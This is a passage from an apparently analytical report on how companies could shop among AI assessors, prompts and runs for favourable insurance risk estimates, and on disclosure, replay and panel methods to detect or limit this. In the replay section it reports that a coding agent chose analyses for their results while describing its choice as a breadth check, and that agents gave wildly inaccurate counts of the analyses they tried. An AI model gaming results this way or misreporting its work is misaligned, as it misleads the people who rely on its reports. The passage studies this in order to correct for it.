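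An honest company may object that a random draw exposes it to luck. With the same standard deviation, a typical lenient assessor would produce an estimate of 6.9% for a battery, and a typical harsh one would produce 14.2% for the same battery. The insurer can reduce this difference by measuring each approved model's severity on old files and correcting for it.

A company can't challenge a secret prompt, and one that insures many products may work out what the prompt rewards. Even without seeing the prompt, a company can test its documents with prompts of its own and adjust the wording. The insurer could publish a hash of the prompt beforehand and reveal the text after the decision, but it would then need a new prompt for the next case.

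The insurer could choose everything, including the assessor, the prompt and the number of runs. This would prevent the company from shopping, but the insurer could then shop for a high estimate to justify a higher premium, so it needs a protocol too. Unlike the company, the insurer can commit to one before it has the evidence file, when it has nothing to test its choices on.

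## Disclosing every run and detecting hidden ones

A registered protocol controls what the company does after registration, but not how many private trials it ran beforehand. Under full disclosure, the company gives the insurer every assessment it has run on the battery, including those trials, so the insurer can see where the filed answer falls among them.

### What a full record contains

For each run, the record needs:

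- the configuration, meaning the model version, prompt, settings, tools and evidence file
- the complete output, including the reasoning
- the start and end times
- whether the run finished, failed or was abandoned, and why
- its purpose, such as testing a prompt or producing the final answer
- its cost

Zhu and Zhang include most of this in a checklist for preregistered evaluations. They ask for a log that researchers can add to but not edit, a register of every excluded run with the reason, and a list of costs that includes aborted runs. Researchers who can't fill in an item must write "unmeasured", so gaps are visible.

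Software can automatically collect much of the information about each run. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for testing LLM judges, stores the exact command and a hash of the prompt for each run. A company that wanted to keep its prompts private could show the insurer only the hashes, and the insurer could still see how often the wording changed.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of LLM judges, has an appendix listing every run in the paper and whether the researchers committed to a prediction beforehand. Few papers disclose that much. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a small pilot audit, scored papers on how fully they disclosed five kinds of information about their evaluations. Papers on AI agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for papers on classical benchmarks. None of the agent benchmark papers reported costs.

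### Reading the record of a small case

Suppose the insurer refuses cover above 2%, and the battery company submits this record:

| Run | Time | Configuration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 | A: first prompt, model X | 4.6% |
| 2 | 09:05 | A | 3.9% |
| 3 | 09:08 | A | Server error, no answer |
| 4 | 09:40 | B: prompt now mentions the cut-off circuit, model X | 3.1% |
| 5 | 09:44 | B | 2.6% |
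| 6 | 09:47 | B | Company stopped the run |
| 7 | 10:20 | C: same prompt as B, model Y | 2.4% |
| 8 | 10:23 | C | 2.2% |
| 9 | 10:26 | C | 1.6% (filed) |

The filed answer is the lowest of seven runs, which have a median of 2.6%. That alone is weak evidence of shopping, because a run picked at random would be the lowest one time in seven. The order of the runs is more suspicious, since the company stopped as soon as an answer fell below 2%.

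The insurer should examine each change of configuration rather than replace 1.6% with the overall median. The company decided how many runs each configuration got, and ten more runs of C would probably have lowered that median without revealing anything new about the battery. B adds a real safety feature that A left out, so the insurer can confirm that the circuit exists and set A aside. The record contains no reason for switching to model Y, but with the corrected prompt, the median is 2.85% for model X and 2.2% for model Y, so the battery is over the limit with either model. There are only five answers from B and C, so the insurer should rerun both before deciding.

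Run 6 also needs an explanation. If the company can read the model's reasoning during a run, it can stop the run if the answer is heading toward a high number. The record should therefore include the partial output. If that output is missing, the insurer can assume that run 6 would have given a high answer, which would raise the median for B to 3.1%.

### Runs made somewhere else

Suppose the company makes runs 1 to 8 on an employee's private account and only run 9 on its official one. The official log would accurately list one run, but it covers only that account, so it can't rule out runs made elsewhere.

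A company can hide runs even if its log is tamper-proof. If each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, nobody can delete or reorder entries without breaking the chain, but the company could keep several chains and submit the most favorable one. Comparing the log with invoices would help, because a company that paid for 200 runs and declared 20 would have to explain the difference. But the company may not submit every invoice, and there are no invoices for runs on its own computers.

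Several arrangements could give the insurer more assurance:

| Arrangement | What it proves | What can stay hidden | What the company has to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration: the company lists its runs | Only that the company made the claim | Any run | The runs it lists |
| Provider-held logs: the model's provider supplies the account's history | Every run in the logs the provider kept | Runs on other accounts, services or computers | Possibly unrelated work on the same account |
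| Single sealed account: the company uses one account for this battery and can't delete anything | Every run on that account | Runs on other accounts, services or computers | All its official work on the battery |
| Signed records: the provider digitally signs each prompt, answer and time | That each submitted answer is genuine | Any run whose record the company withholds | The records it submits |
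| Reader-run assessment: the insurer makes the runs | How many runs the insurer made | The company's private practice runs | The whole evidence file |

Self-declaration is the least expensive method, but it relies on honesty. *GardenBench* (2026) cites earlier research showing that AI companies often publish their own evaluations selectively. Signed declarations are still useful if false ones carry a penalty, because an employee or a later lawsuit may expose the falsehood.

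Signed records are more useful if the provider numbers them. A company that submits records 3, 8 and 20 from one account reveals that at least 17 others exist. A sealed account would also show the insurer those runs, without exposing unrelated work.

An AI developer under assessment could learn the test questions if it kept logs of an outside evaluator's prompts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the EU's code of practice limits how far developers may store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs to their models and the models' outputs.

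An assessment run by the insurer gives the strongest proof about the official result. But the company can still practise on similar models before handing over its evidence file, and the insurer has to show that it didn't shop for a high estimate itself. Under any of these arrangements, an independent auditor could read the full log and tell the insurer only the number of runs, the spread of answers and where the filed answer ranks among them.

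### Testing whether a filed answer is typical

The insurer can look for signs of hidden reruns without a log by repeating the filed request many times and checking whether the filed answer falls in the lowest tenth of the results. The chance of this is 10% if the company made only one run, but 88% if it filed the lowest of 20 runs.

Settling the matter takes several files. Five single-run answers would all fall in the lowest tenth once in 100,000 times, whereas five best-of-20 answers would do so about half the time. The test works only while the provider still offers the model and its behavior hasn't changed. It also can't detect that a company chose a lenient model or prompt and then filed a typical answer from it.

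### Replaying an agent's analysis

Even a complete log of runs can miss selection within a run. Suppose the company gives an AI agent the service records of 2,000 batteries and asks whether the company's new cells overheat less often. The agent tries several analyses and reports one with a p-value of 0.02. The insurer can't tell from the log how much the result influenced which analysis the agent reported.

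*Inference after coding agents* proposes a way to measure this, which relies on the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of its first attempt:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data, each much smaller than the full dataset.
2. Run the agent's original analysis code on each subsample. Call a subsample favourable if the p-value is no higher than the one the agent reported, and unfavourable if it is higher.
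3. Give fresh copies of the agent the original prompt and one subsample each, taking some from both groups. Record how often they choose the same analysis as the original agent.
4. Correct the reported p-value:

corrected *p* = *p* × *f* / (*p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × *u*)

Here *f* is the share of replays that choose the original analysis on favourable subsamples, and *u* is the share on unfavourable ones.

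If there is no real effect, a valid analysis fixed in advance gives a p-value of 0.02 or less in 2% of datasets. An agent that prefers the analysis when its result looks good reports such values more than 2% of the time, and the formula estimates how often. If *f* and *u* are equal, the formula leaves the p-value unchanged.

The researchers tried this on survey data from 46 countries about immigration and support for welfare. They asked GPT-6-Luna for its most compelling finding, and it returned a result with a p-value of 0.0123. In replays, the agent chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.030, which is about 2.4 times the original but still significant. The agent logged its comparison of outcomes as a check on breadth, not a search for a result, yet it picked the outcome with "the clearest negative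 estimate".

The subsamples have to be small because the full dataset led the agent to this analysis, and near-copies of it would tend to lead the agent there again. They must also look like ordinary data. The researchers avoided repeating records within a subsample and updated the data description to match, because agents in early trials had noticed discrepancies and spent time trying to resolve them.

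### How well replay works

The main tests had no real effect to find, so a sound method should report a significant result about 5% of the time.

| Test | Significant before correction | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| A simple program that usually picks the smallest of six p-values, 400 datasets | 22% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna on a simulated employment programme, 99 datasets | 98% | 5.1% |
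| GPT-6-Luna on data from three economics studies, 102 datasets | 97% | 5.9% |

The 22% follows from the program's rule, which picks the smallest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. For the economics studies, the researchers shuffled who had received the treatment or invented a treatment that never took place.

The correction also misses some real effects. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test found a significant effect in 49.5% of datasets, compared with 78.8% for a test fixed in advance. For a rise of 9.6 points, the figures were 87.9% and 99.0%. A preregistered analysis is therefore better when the company can specify one.

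Replay is also expensive. The economics tests used 240 replays per analysis, which would cost $840 at $3.50 each, the cost of one of Gao and Xiao's analyses. In the simulated programme with no effect, even 640 replays never reproduced the original analysis for 19 of the 99 datasets. The method gives no estimate in such cases and treats the result as not significant.

Asking the agent how many analyses it tried is easier but unreliable. In 200 runs on data with no effect, the count GPT-6.1-Sol gave ranged from 12 to 1,252. Agents often corrected for the number of tests somewhere in their reports, but they never returned the corrected p-value as their main finding.

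The method depends on several assumptions:

- The company fixed the prompt without looking at the data.
- The insurer can run the same agent with the same tools and settings.
- The agent's selection on small subsamples is at least as strong as on the full data.
- The agent chooses the original analysis often enough to measure. A prompt such as "find me something interesting" may produce a different analysis nearly every time.
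- The data consist of independent units, such as separate batteries. The method doesn't cover time series.
- The original analysis would have given a valid p-value if the company had fixed it in advance.
- The agent's code works, and the agent describes its analysis accurately, so that the researchers can tell when two analyses match.

Replay isn't possible for the 1.1% that the battery company filed, because that figure is a judgement based on documents, with no p-value and no large set of independent records to sample from.

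### Why a person's choices are harder to replay

The researchers exclude human revision of the prompt from their method because they can't replay it. Suppose the company opens 20 private sessions, specifies a different analysis in each and files the analysis with the lowest p-value. If the tests are independent and there is no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 0.05 level.

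The insurer receives only the winning prompt. When it replays the agent, the agent carries out the prescribed analysis on every subsample, so *f* and *u* are both 100% and the correction leaves the p-value unchanged. The company, not the agent, did the selecting when it closed the other 19 sessions.

The same could happen with an agent that resists searching for results, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, which showed almost no selection when it reanalysed data on a minimum wage increase.

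Replay could reproduce the company's choice of which result to file if a program made that choice. For example, if a script ran all 20 prompts and filed the lowest p-value, the insurer could treat the whole script as the agent and replay it. But a company that wants to hide its selection would not hand over the script.

### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official guidance is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which came out in July 2026. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union, and the guide is for outside evaluators who run automated tests of AI models. It advises them to:

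- record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones
- document each change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results
- keep full logs from the tested model and from any LLM judge
- label each run as debugging, development or final
- develop prompts on different test questions from those used for the final score

These records would reveal most of the shopping done on an evaluator's own accounts. Under the guide, they are meant to help others judge whether a test was fair, but evaluators don't have to give readers the full set.

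The guide mostly covers tests of what a model can do, where evaluators often try many settings to get its best performance. If the test measures a dangerous ability, choosing the best result makes the model look riskier. A developer who wanted a low risk rating would instead stop after a few half-hearted attempts, so readers also need the record to see how hard the evaluators tried.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a statement from the same network (AAIMES), recommends that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. It also suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. It doesn't recommend disclosing the number of runs or the discarded results.

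The statement recommends confidence intervals for almost all results. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%. That interval accounts for luck in which questions the test includes, but not for an evaluator running the test 20 times and reporting the best score.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a research proposal, goes further. Its template records whether evaluators kept complete logs, including failures and retries, whether they time-stamped any departures from the plan, and which results they had committed in advance to report.

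### What the law requires

Neither the EU's code of practice nor the recent US state laws on advanced AI appear to require developers to disclose every run behind a risk assessment.

The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, who can choose to comply with the AI Act in another way. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes model reports, high-level public summaries and records that developers keep for at least ten years. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information from developers, so it could ask for run logs where they exist.

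Among US states, Illinois has gone furthest in requiring independent audits. Its law requires large frontier developers to have one every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York have no such requirement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, and these could include run logs. But DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as checking compliance with the law's provisions on developers' safety frameworks. If a developer committed in its framework to recording every run, the auditor could check whether it had done so. Without such a commitment, the auditor may have no reason to count the runs. The public sees less than the auditor because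 developers only have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

None of these rules would apply to a battery company that uses someone else's model. Its insurer would have to put the duty to disclose runs in the contract, for example by requiring a signed list of every run and voiding cover if the list is false.

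## Panels of AI assessors with combined outputs

If the insurer relies on every answer instead of one, the company can't pick which one counts. In a panel, the parties fix the assessors, prompts and number of runs in advance, as in a preregistered protocol, and combine all the answers by a stated rule. A single very low answer then changes the combined result only a little.

The insurer should also see the spread of the members' answers, because a combined figure of 5% could come from answers that all fell between 4% and 6% or from answers that ranged from 1% to 30%.

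Using a panel with combined outputs prevents a company from choosing among the individual members' assessments. The company may still be able to run the whole panel several times, or to choose which models belong to it.

### Combining five answers

Suppose five members give 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%. The insurer could take the mean or the median. It could also use a trimmed mean, which drops the lowest and highest answers and averages the rest, or a log-odds pool, which averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability. The table shows how one extreme answer changes the result under each rule.

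| Rule | Original five answers | 3% becomes 0.1% | 7% becomes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| Median | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Log-odds pool | 4.8% | 2.5% | 7.2% |

One very lenient member who answers 0.1% roughly halves the probability given by the log-odds pool, because 0.1% is further from 5% in log-odds than 40% is. The mean barely changes with that lenient member, but it more than doubles when one member answers 40%. The company would need three lenient members out of five to push the median below 3%.

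The median gives little weight to the 40% answer, which is a drawback if the member that gave it was the only one to notice a design fault. The insurer should read the reasoning behind outlying answers whichever rule it uses.

The rule for combining outputs seems to matter little for accuracy. When Alur and colleagues combined ten forecasts per question, the Brier score was 0.1140 with the mean, 0.1142 with the trimmed mean and 0.1138 with the median. All ten forecasts came from one system, so the test included no consistently lenient assessor. Still, an insurer can probably use the median, which resists outliers, without losing accuracy.

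Some rules also adjust the combined figure afterwards. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge toward 50%, so they multiplied the log-odds of the combined forecast by √3, which improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The same adjustment would turn a panel mean of 5% into 0.6%. Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%, which is little support for using the adjustment on a rare battery fire. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, instead kept every combined forecast between 5% and 95%, a rule under which no battery could get an estimate below 5%. A company that may pick the adjustment after seeing the answers could therefore change its estimate substantially with little need to shop for assessors or prompts.

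### Shopping for a whole panel

Suppose each of *n* members has an error with standard deviation *s*, and any two members' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their sum consists of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, so

variance of the mean = [*n s*² + *n*(*n* − 1) *r s*²] / *n*² = *s*² [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

and the panel's standard deviation is *s*√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). With 25 independent members this is 0.2*s*. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.72*s*, and no number of further members can bring it below 0.71*s*.

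By the best-of-N formula, a company that runs 20 panels and files the lowest result lowers its reported risk by 1.87 of these standard deviations on average. The table shows the effect for the illustrative assessor whose typical estimate is 10%, with *s* = 0.54 in log-odds when the model, prompt and run all vary. Each panel has 25 members and uses a log-odds pool.

| What the company shops for | Average gain | Best of 20 | Chance of getting under a 5% limit |
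|---|---|---|---|
| Single assessments | 1.87*s* | 3.9% | 82% |
| Panels, *r* = 0 | 0.37*s* | 8.3% | Almost none |
| Panels, *r* = 0.2 | 0.90*s* | 6.4% | 4% |
| Panels, *r* = 0.5 | 1.35*s* | 5.1% | 42% |
| Panels, *r* = 0.8 | 1.68*s* | 4.3% | 72% |

The last three rows assume that the members' shared error differs between panels, as it might if the company gave all the members a new prompt each time. If the company reruns the same panel with the same prompt, the shared error stays the same and only the members' separate errors vary. The gain is then 1.87*s*√((1 − *r*)/*n*), or 0.26*s* at a correlation of 0.5. So correlation helps the company only if it can change what the members have in common, and an insurer that fixes the prompt and the evidence file gets most of the protection a panel can offer.

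Cost won't stop the company. Twenty panels of 25 members take 500 runs, or $1,750 at $3.50 each.

### How often models make the same mistakes

A useful way to read a correlation is to ask how many independent members would give an equally steady mean. Rearranging the formula above gives

effective members = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time.

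More recent models may overlap more in their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. That figure is rough, with a confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.68, because each model made only about 30 errors. Ten judges made from five small open models were much less accurate, and their errors were much less correlated.

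Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different providers shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models with no publicly known connection that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. A panel that included both would in effect have one fewer independent assessor than it appeared to.

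Adding a new prompt to a panel usually contributes even less independent information than adding a new model. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, used 21 judge configurations. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation is unavoidable. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are off by 70 percentage points, although neither made a mistake.

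| Study | Members | Average correlation | Effective members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

These correlations don't belong in the table of shopped panels because they measure how often members fail on the same questions. For any one battery, that shared failure may stay the same however often the company runs the panel, which makes the panel less accurate but gives the company nothing to select. The company benefits when members react similarly to something it can change, such as the prompt.

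A panel of different models will average away most of a prompt's effect if the models respond differently to the same wording, as Messing's safety judges did, but will keep most of it if they respond alike, as most models did to gain and loss framings.

### Juries of reruns

The cheapest panel is several runs of one model. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested such panels on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons between two answers. The correlation between runs' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. A single run of the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time, a panel of three 47.5% and a panel of five 48.2%.

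That model did worse than a coin toss, so adding independent copies to the jury should have made it less accurate. The better evidence is that a formula assuming independence mispredicted jury accuracy on this test by a median of about 8 percentage points, while one that included the measured correlation was off by less than 1. Juries that mixed models were also less accurate than juries of independent members would be. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation along with the size of a jury.

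### Are panels more accurate?

An identity that Aitchison and colleagues take from earlier work on machine learning shows what averaging can achieve. For an outcome *y* of 1 or 0,

(panel mean − *y*)² = average of members' (forecast − *y*)² − average of (forecast − panel mean)²

Suppose two members forecast 20% and 40%, and the event doesn't happen. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 10 points from the panel mean of 30%, so the average squared distance from the mean is 0.01. Subtracting this from 0.10 gives the panel's squared error, 0.09. The panel's squared error is never larger than the members' average, and the gap grows as the members disagree more. But it can easily be larger than the best member's, which here is 0.04.

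*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) describes a tournament in which models compared 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter while fundraising was still under way. The researchers later checked the predicted rankings against the money raised. The best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74, and combining the top three models or all twenty gave a worse result. One pair of strong models reached 0.77, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

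*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Comparing a panel with its best member favors the single model, because researchers pick that model after seeing the results. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated their test with 26 new projects, the models' performance in the two rounds correlated at only about 0.54, so someone who had to pick the best model beforehand might well have picked a different one.

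Hindsight also affects the studies that favour panels. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker forecasters could match the strongest one in their group. In 11 of 16 groups, at least one pair did, using weights learned from other questions. Only 28% of the 1,121 pairs succeeded this way, and 6% did when the researchers took a simple mean. The researchers identified the successful pairs from the test questions themselves, so although the result shows that good pairs exist, it doesn't show that anyone could have picked them in advance. Using panels of three to five hardly changed the number of groups with a successful combination.

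Aitchison and colleagues scored all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one. The best combination used four of the models. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but leaving it out reduced accuracy the most because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. The test used 113 questions and reported no confidence intervals, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives theoretical support for considering how models differ as well as how accurate they are. It proves that picking the most accurate models is best when their errors are independent, and attributes the failures of this approach in practice to correlated errors.

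### Simulated experts

*Scalable Delphi* comes closest to the panels that a risk assessor might use. It gives five expert roles to one model, collects their estimates and reasons, and shows each role a summary before asking again. To test accuracy, the researchers had such panels predict, in a single round, how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. Predictions from the two leading models correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The researchers gave the panels other agents' results, which made this task much easier than estimating the risk of a new product.

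Giving one model different roles added little variety. In a reconstruction of the human study of ransomware, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while estimates from the same role on two different models differed by 4.8. After the roles had seen a summary of the estimates, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models shrank only to 4.4. A reader who saw only one model's final spread would think the estimate far more certain than it is. The researchers recommend checking the first-round spread and the disagreement between models. SaferAI's simulated panel also gave five profiles to one model, and a second model would have added more variety than a sixth profile.

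### Accuracy and resistance to shopping

An insurer may still want a panel, even if it is slightly less accurate than the best single model. A company could cite the Kickstarter tournament to justify filing one model's answer, and then claim that the model with the lowest risk estimate is the best one. The insurer can't object unless it knows which model is best at judging batteries. If it has enough old cases to identify that model, requiring it in advance may serve the insurer better than a panel.

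Hossain and colleagues' results show that a panel's diversity and accuracy can conflict. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the number of effective members from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. But the enlarged panel was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the enlarged panel was more accurate.

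### Errors that averaging leaves in place

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that divides forecasting error into systematic bias, missing information and random noise. Averaging a panel's forecasts reduces the noise but does not remove a bias that all members share. Spiro's three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points, so their mean was 11 points too high.

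Sycophantic drift works the same way. Suppose the company's opinion in the prompt lowers every run of the illustrative assessor by 0.3 in log-odds, from 10% to 7.6%, and the insurer's limit is 8%. With a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs, a single run falls below the limit 61% of the time. The mean of 25 runs does so 91% of the time, because averaging reduces the random error that sometimes puts a single run over the limit. If drift moves the typical answer past the limit, a panel makes the wrong decision more likely. A panel of several models would show their average drift, which could be smaller if the requester's opinion affects some of them less.

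Panel members can also misread a question in the same way. One question in the ransomware study asked how much money victims pay, counting only those who do pay. The briefing gave a payment rate of 30% and an average payment of $550,000, and in each of two panels, four of the five simulated experts started from the product of the two. Their agreement gave no sign of the error. The researchers found the cause by reading the experts' reasoning, and they fixed it by stating the question more clearly.

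A selective evidence file is harder to spot. As with the battery file that omitted three failed tests, every member that reasons correctly will reach the same misleading answer. The spread will be close to zero, which the insurer may take as a sign of quality. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes research in which giving each member a different part of the evidence prevented herding and led to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same file. Dividing the evidence may help members examine a file more carefully, but it doesn't restore the missing tests.

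### Choosing the members

A company that picks the panel can shop for a rating without discarding any runs. Pinto and colleagues' five models gave the fictional technology firm average risk ratings of 1.50, 1.69, 1.73, 1.87 and 2.92. By choosing three of the five, the firm could get a mean from 1.64 to 2.17, but a median only from 1.69 to 1.87. Here too, the combining rule limits how much the firm can change the result by shopping.

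A company has more room to choose a favourable panel when more models are available. There are 120 ways to choose three members from ten models. If the models' severity has a standard deviation of 0.4 in log-odds and the typical estimate is 10%, the three most lenient models would give a combined estimate of about 6.8%. The company could identify those three from past cases and still register them and disclose every run.

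The legitimate way to choose panel members, as with prompts, is to test them on old batteries with known fire histories. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend choosing the voting rule on a small set of trusted examples before applying it to new cases. When they transferred an automatic selector to eight fact-checking datasets, it chose a plain majority vote every time, so the simplest rule may often be good enough.

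The insurer can also use old cases to measure the correlation between members. However, Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a few members, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable. The insurer should therefore check each member's record as well as the average correlation.

The protocol should also name a substitute for each panel member, because a company that is free to choose replacements can pick a lenient model.
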